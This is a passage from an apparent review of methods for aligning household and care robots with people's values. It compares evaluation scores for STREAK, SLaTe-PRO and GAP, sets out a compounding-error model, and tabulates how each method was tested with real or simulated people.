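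| Method | F1 score, offline | F1 score, person simulated by a language model | F1 score, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |

STREAK had the better offline score, but with the person simulated by a language model it created more extra work than the person's entire normal routine. One explanation is that mistakes lead to further mistakes. Patel and Chernova assume that a robot starts with an error rate of $\varepsilon_0$ and that each error adds $k$ to it, so that after $n$ errors the rate is

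$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon_0 + nk)$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $k = 0.01$, the robot makes 90 mistakes in about 235 actions on average, and after that it gets every action wrong. An offline test doesn't reveal this decline because the record never changes in response to the robot. The steady increase in the error rate is an assumption, but it fits the collapse in the scores.

GAP did better with the same simulated person. It saved 17.7 per cent of the person's actions, while 11.7 per cent of them became corrections of something the robot had misplaced. Patel and Chernova report the two figures separately because how much a correction matters depends on the task and the person. Their current measure gives most actions the same weight, so moving a diary counts the same as moving a cereal bowl. A test of values should also keep separate counts of calls made against instructions, private things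 the robot handled and reminders given after a clear refusal.

### Evidence from people and from hardware

Researchers have tested most of these methods only partly under realistic conditions. Some asked real people but did not train a robot, while others trained simulated robots for simulated people.

| Method | Source of the values or judgements | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human types for teamwork | Data from experiments with people | A small industrial robot |
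| Reward clustering (PREC) | Scripted users | Simulated walking bodies |
| Clusters with shared value scores | Simulated agents; real train-route choices for an earlier version | Simulated firefighters and cars |
| Reflective dialogue | 30 people | Predictions of their judgements |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people | Written group statements |
| Household norm survey | 736 people | Opinions about imagined robots |
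| Robot constitutions | Model-written rules; human votes on test questions | Answers about images and text; a demonstration of a robot rejecting actions |
| RobotValues | Language models, with checks by the researchers | Choices between written actions |
| GAP | Crowdsourced routines and a simulated person | Simulated homes |

The work on human types comes closest to a full test, but it concerned how people like to carry out a shared task rather than conflicts between values such as safety and privacy. Kim and colleagues also cite research that fits machines to individual preferences, including exoskeleton gaits, assistive robots for people with motor impairments, and social robots in education. An exoskeleton mainly has to suit its wearer, whereas the care robot has to act on the woman's wishes when her daughter objects. A trial of that would need real families, a harmless substitute for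 the medicine, and a nurse who can stop the robot.
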